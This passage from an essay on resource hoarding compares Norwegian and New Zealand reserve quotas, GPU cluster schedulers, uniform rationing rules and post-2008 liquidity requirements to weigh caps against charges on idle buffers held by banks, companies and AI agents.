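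The charge may not explain all of the increase in trading, because Norges Bank also began to drain surplus reserves at the same time. Banks with less cash would have traded more even without a charge. Some of the new loans also met no real need. As Norges Bank's *Background for the system for managing bank reserves in Norway* points out, a bank below its quota could profit by borrowing at a low rate and depositing the money at the full rate. Such a loan moves cash to a bank with unused quota, whether or not that bank is short of cash. *The Norwegian overnight interbank market during the Covid pandemic* (Akram, Findreng and Smith, 2023) reports that trading fell sharply again when the central bank lent generously during the pandemic.

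New Zealand used a similar system for thirteen years. Its central bank, the RBNZ, had planned to start it on September 3, 2007, but moved the date up to August 24 after the crisis began. RBNZ (2007) presented the earlier start and a temporary offer to lend against bank bills as ways to ease pressure between banks. The RBNZ abolished the quotas in March 2020, during another crisis, and its *The Reserve Bank Is Committed To Ensuring Smooth Market Functioning* gives additional flexibility as the reason.

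The RBNZ has since decided not to bring the quotas back. In a 2025 speech, Craigie, an RBNZ official, suggested a gap of at least 15 basis points between the rate at which it lends cash and the rate it pays on deposits. The RBNZ's *Summary of submissions* gives the planned gap as 10 basis points, all on the lending side. With such a gap, a bank pays for borrowing cash it doesn't need, but nobody has to decide how much each bank should hold.

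A charge on reserves can change who holds them without changing the total. With servers or spare parts, it can also reduce the total.

### Use it or lose it

A supplier can take back idle units instead of charging for them, but it first needs a way to tell which units are idle. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) counts a machine as idle if its GPU has been less than 5 percent busy for 30 minutes.

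Suppose a company reserves 1,000 chips but has work for only 300. A rule that reclaims any chip below 5 percent use would free the other 700, unless the company ran a little pointless work on each of them. A stricter rule might let the company keep its chips only if at least 80 percent were busy, and the company would then have to run pointless work on 500 chips. Faking that much use is more expensive, but if the company does it anyway, the chips use electricity and are still unavailable to anyone else. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues report in *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* that a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them about 80 percent busy, and that some users ran empty loops to reach the target.

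The rule also doesn't account for buffers being useful while idle. A spare server that has gone unused for a month may still have been worth keeping in case its owner needed it, and the owner will resist giving it up without a way to get it back.

Wang and colleagues therefore let groups borrow one another's idle quota, but the scheduler can take it back. Each group's score is the number of GPUs it has for its guaranteed jobs divided by the smaller of its demand and its quota, and the group with the lowest score goes first. A group with a quota of 10 GPUs that wants 8 and has 4 scores 0.5. If it claims to want 100, it still gains a little, but its score falls only to 0.4 because demand above the quota doesn't count.

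In simulations based on about 27,000 recorded jobs, the system raised average GPU use to 70.6 percent and cut waiting times by 46 percent compared with the best similar scheduler. Some of the improvement came from predicting job lengths and running two jobs on one GPU. A bank could not lend cash on these terms, because the borrower may already have paid it to someone else.

Long waits and low use can occur together without hoarding. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a cluster whose GPUs ran at 29 percent of capacity over ten days, while the median job that needed several GPUs waited two days. But a GPU at 29 percent may be running a job that needs the whole GPU for short bursts. A rule based only on average use can't distinguish that job from an unused reservation.

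### Rules that remove the gain from over-ordering

Caps and charges act on what agents hold. A supplier can also change how it divides a shortage, so that customers gain nothing by ordering more than they want. Proportional rationing invites inflated orders. Under uniform rationing, the supplier sets one limit, $\lambda$, and gives each customer either its order $x_i$ or the limit, whichever is smaller:

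$$a_i = \min(x_i, \lambda), \qquad \sum_i \min(x_i, \lambda) = \text{supply}.$$

Suppose a supplier has 90 units for three customers that want 20, 40 and 60.

| Rule | Honest orders | The third orders 120 | The third splits its 60 between two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 15, 30, 45 | 10, 20, 60 | 15, 30, 45 |
| Uniform | 20, 35, 35 | 20, 35, 35 | 20, 23.3, 46.7 |

Under the uniform rule, the third customer gains nothing by ordering more, because it is already at the limit, and ordering less could only reduce what it gets. Sprumont (1991) proved in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* that this is the only rule under which no customer can gain by misstating its order, customers are treated alike, and nobody gets more than they want in a shortage. The proof assumes that each customer has an ideal amount and is worse off the further its share is from that amount.

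Proportional rationing may have no equilibrium, or stable set of orders. Lariviere and Cachon (1999) found in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* that a customer could then justify any order above its need, however large. The uniform rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which everyone orders what they want.

People do not always see this. In *Ordering behavior and the impact of allocation mechanisms* (2022), Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz had volunteers in two Dutch laboratories play retailers ordering from a shared warehouse. Gürbüz reports that 45 percent of orders were honest under the uniform rule, compared with less than 10 percent under the alternatives. AI agents might find the honest strategy more reliably, but nobody seems to have tested them in this game.

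The uniform rule also has drawbacks. It sets the same limit for customers that would lose a great deal from a missing unit and for those that would lose little. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) shows that switching to a rule that makes customers order honestly can lower profits for the supplier and even for the customers. *Capacity Allocation Under Retail Competition* (Cho and Tang, 2014) shows that when retailers sell in the same market, some may inflate their orders even under uniform rationing. These retailers care about how much their rivals receive as well as about their own share.

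More importantly for hoarding, an honest order can include a large buffer. If all 100 agents want 17 units because they fear a shortage, each will truthfully ask for 17 and get 15. They will still fear a shortage, and some units will still sit idle.

Many computing clusters use the uniform rule, under the name max-min fairness. Ghodsi and colleagues extend it to jobs that need several resources. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. One user's tasks each need 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and another user's each need 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. The scheduler runs three of the first user's tasks and two of the second's, so that each user gets two thirds of the resource it uses most heavily.

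A scheduler that applies the rule afresh at every moment gives a user no credit today for having taken little yesterday. According to *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021), this can be very unfair over time. In some of the schemes that *Credit Fairness* (2026) examines, users earn credits when others borrow resources they give up, and spend credits when they borrow. Such a scheme would reward a cautious agent for releasing its buffer, and the agent could draw on the credits later as a kind of buffer.

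### The case against limits

Agents hold buffers to guard against disruptions, so a cap on holdings can make shortages more likely. Suppose a false rumor stops all lending for one day, before any agent has had time to react. An agent holding 13.8 units has a 10 percent chance of running short that day. With a cap of 12 units, the chance would be 25 percent, or about 15 more failures per 100 agents. If lending had stopped for a good reason and stayed stopped, capped agents would face that 25 percent risk every day, while agents with 17 units would face a daily risk of 1 percent.

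A cap can also start the rush it is meant to prevent. Suppose the regulator sets a cap of 15 and says that next year's caps will depend on each agent's holdings this year. Agents that were content with 13.8 now have a reason to fill up to 15. Together they take the last 116 units from the pool, although none has become more worried about its needs.

Evasion may be easier for AI agents than for banks. A company can run ten agents as easily as one, so a cap on each agent barely limits the company, and a cap on each company may lead it to use subsidiaries. In the table above, splitting an order helped under the uniform rule but not under the proportional one, so a supplier that switches rules to stop one form of gaming may encourage another. Agents can also disguise what they hold. A company could sign a long lease for servers in the name of a friendly customer, or keep spare parts half assembled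 and call them work in progress. Ghodsi and colleagues describe users who found their quota for one type of task too low and ran those tasks in slots meant for another.

Enforcement falls hardest on companies that report honestly. Companies that hide their buffers stay protected against shortages, and the regulator's figures then understate the idle supply.

### Why regulators asked banks to hold more

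After 2008, regulators in most large economies set minimum holdings for banks rather than caps. The main new rule, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of severe withdrawals. A bank that could lose $50 billion in such a month must hold at least that much in these assets.

Regulators had seen banks fail or need rescue because they relied on borrowing that could suddenly disappear. A bank that keeps too little cash also harms others, since it may have to sell assets quickly or call in loans in a crisis. It has less reason to hold cash if it expects a central bank to help. On this view, banks held too little before the crisis, even if some held too much during it. Gale and Yorulmazer's finding of both too little liquidity and inefficient hoarding is consistent with both.

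The choice is good evidence against a permanent cap on cash but weaker evidence against caps on servers. Banks can meet much of the requirement with government bonds, and central banks can supply the reserves. But if a regulator ordered every company to keep spare GPUs, the chips would at first have to come from other users.

A required buffer can also be hard to use when it is needed. The economist Charles Goodhart compared it to a rule that one taxi must always wait at the station. A traveler who arrives late at night finds the taxi there, but the driver can't take him because the station would then have none. The liquidity coverage ratio allows banks to fall below the minimum under stress, but a bank that does so may alarm its lenders. In March 2020, regulators encouraged banks to use their buffers, but most large banks stayed above the minimum. This isn't clear evidence that banks were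 unwilling to go lower, because central banks were by then supplying so much cash that many may not have needed to.

One remedy would be to lower the requirement for all banks at once when a published measure of stress crosses a threshold. A bank that then used its buffer would reveal little about itself. A cap on agents' holdings could use a similar trigger to tighten the rule instead of loosening it. The cap would apply only when the pool was nearly empty, so agents could still build buffers in quiet times.

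### What a regulator has to know

To set a good cap, a regulator must know how much each agent needs, how much that need varies, and how much it rises when other agents' needs rise. The regulator must also know who owns which accounts and how quickly freed units can reach an agent that runs short. Tirole's *Illiquidity and All Its Friends* explains why no single statistic captures even a bank's liquidity.

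Norges Bank could see every bank's reserves and still found quotas hard to set. Among the largest banks, neither total assets nor the size of payments clearly predicted how much a bank kept on deposit. Norges Bank ended up grouping banks and choosing quotas mainly to encourage trading. Because banks could lend to one another, setting the wrong quota for one bank did limited damage.

A charge requires the regulator to know less about individual agents than a cap does. Suppose 10 of the 100 agents have needs that vary twice as much as the others', and the regulator doesn't know which ones. If every agent is capped at 15 units, the volatile agents run short on about 20 percent of days and the rest on about 5 percent. With a charge of about 6 per idle unit instead, the volatile agents would hold about 19 units each and the rest about 14.5, for the same total of about 1,500. Every agent would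 then run short on about 6.5 percent of days. The group's average daily shortfall would be about 9 units instead of 12, and no agent would have to prove that its needs were unusual.

The regulator could find the right charge by trial, raising it when the pool shrinks and lowering it when units pile up unused. The scheduler in *GFS* (2025) adjusts quotas in a similar way. It lends idle GPUs to less important jobs, lending fewer when it must protect important ones and more when it can safely shorten the queue.

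Trial and error is risky near a tipping point, because a rumor can spread faster than a regulator can revise a charge. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity is better when harm rises steeply past a certain total, and a charge is better when harm rises gradually. In the example, harm rises very steeply once the agents want more than 1,500 units. A charge also has little effect on an agent instructed never to miss a payroll. If the agent counts missing a unit as a loss of 10,000, it would still hold about 19 units at a charge of 10, whether or not the payroll matters that much.

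A charge that rises automatically as the pool empties would have some advantages of both. It would be close to zero with 116 units left and high with 7 left, like the harm that holding an idle unit does to others. A cloud company could set such a charge on its own machines, since it knows how many it has left and doesn't need to know why customers want them. But it would collect the money, so it might profit from letting its pool run low.
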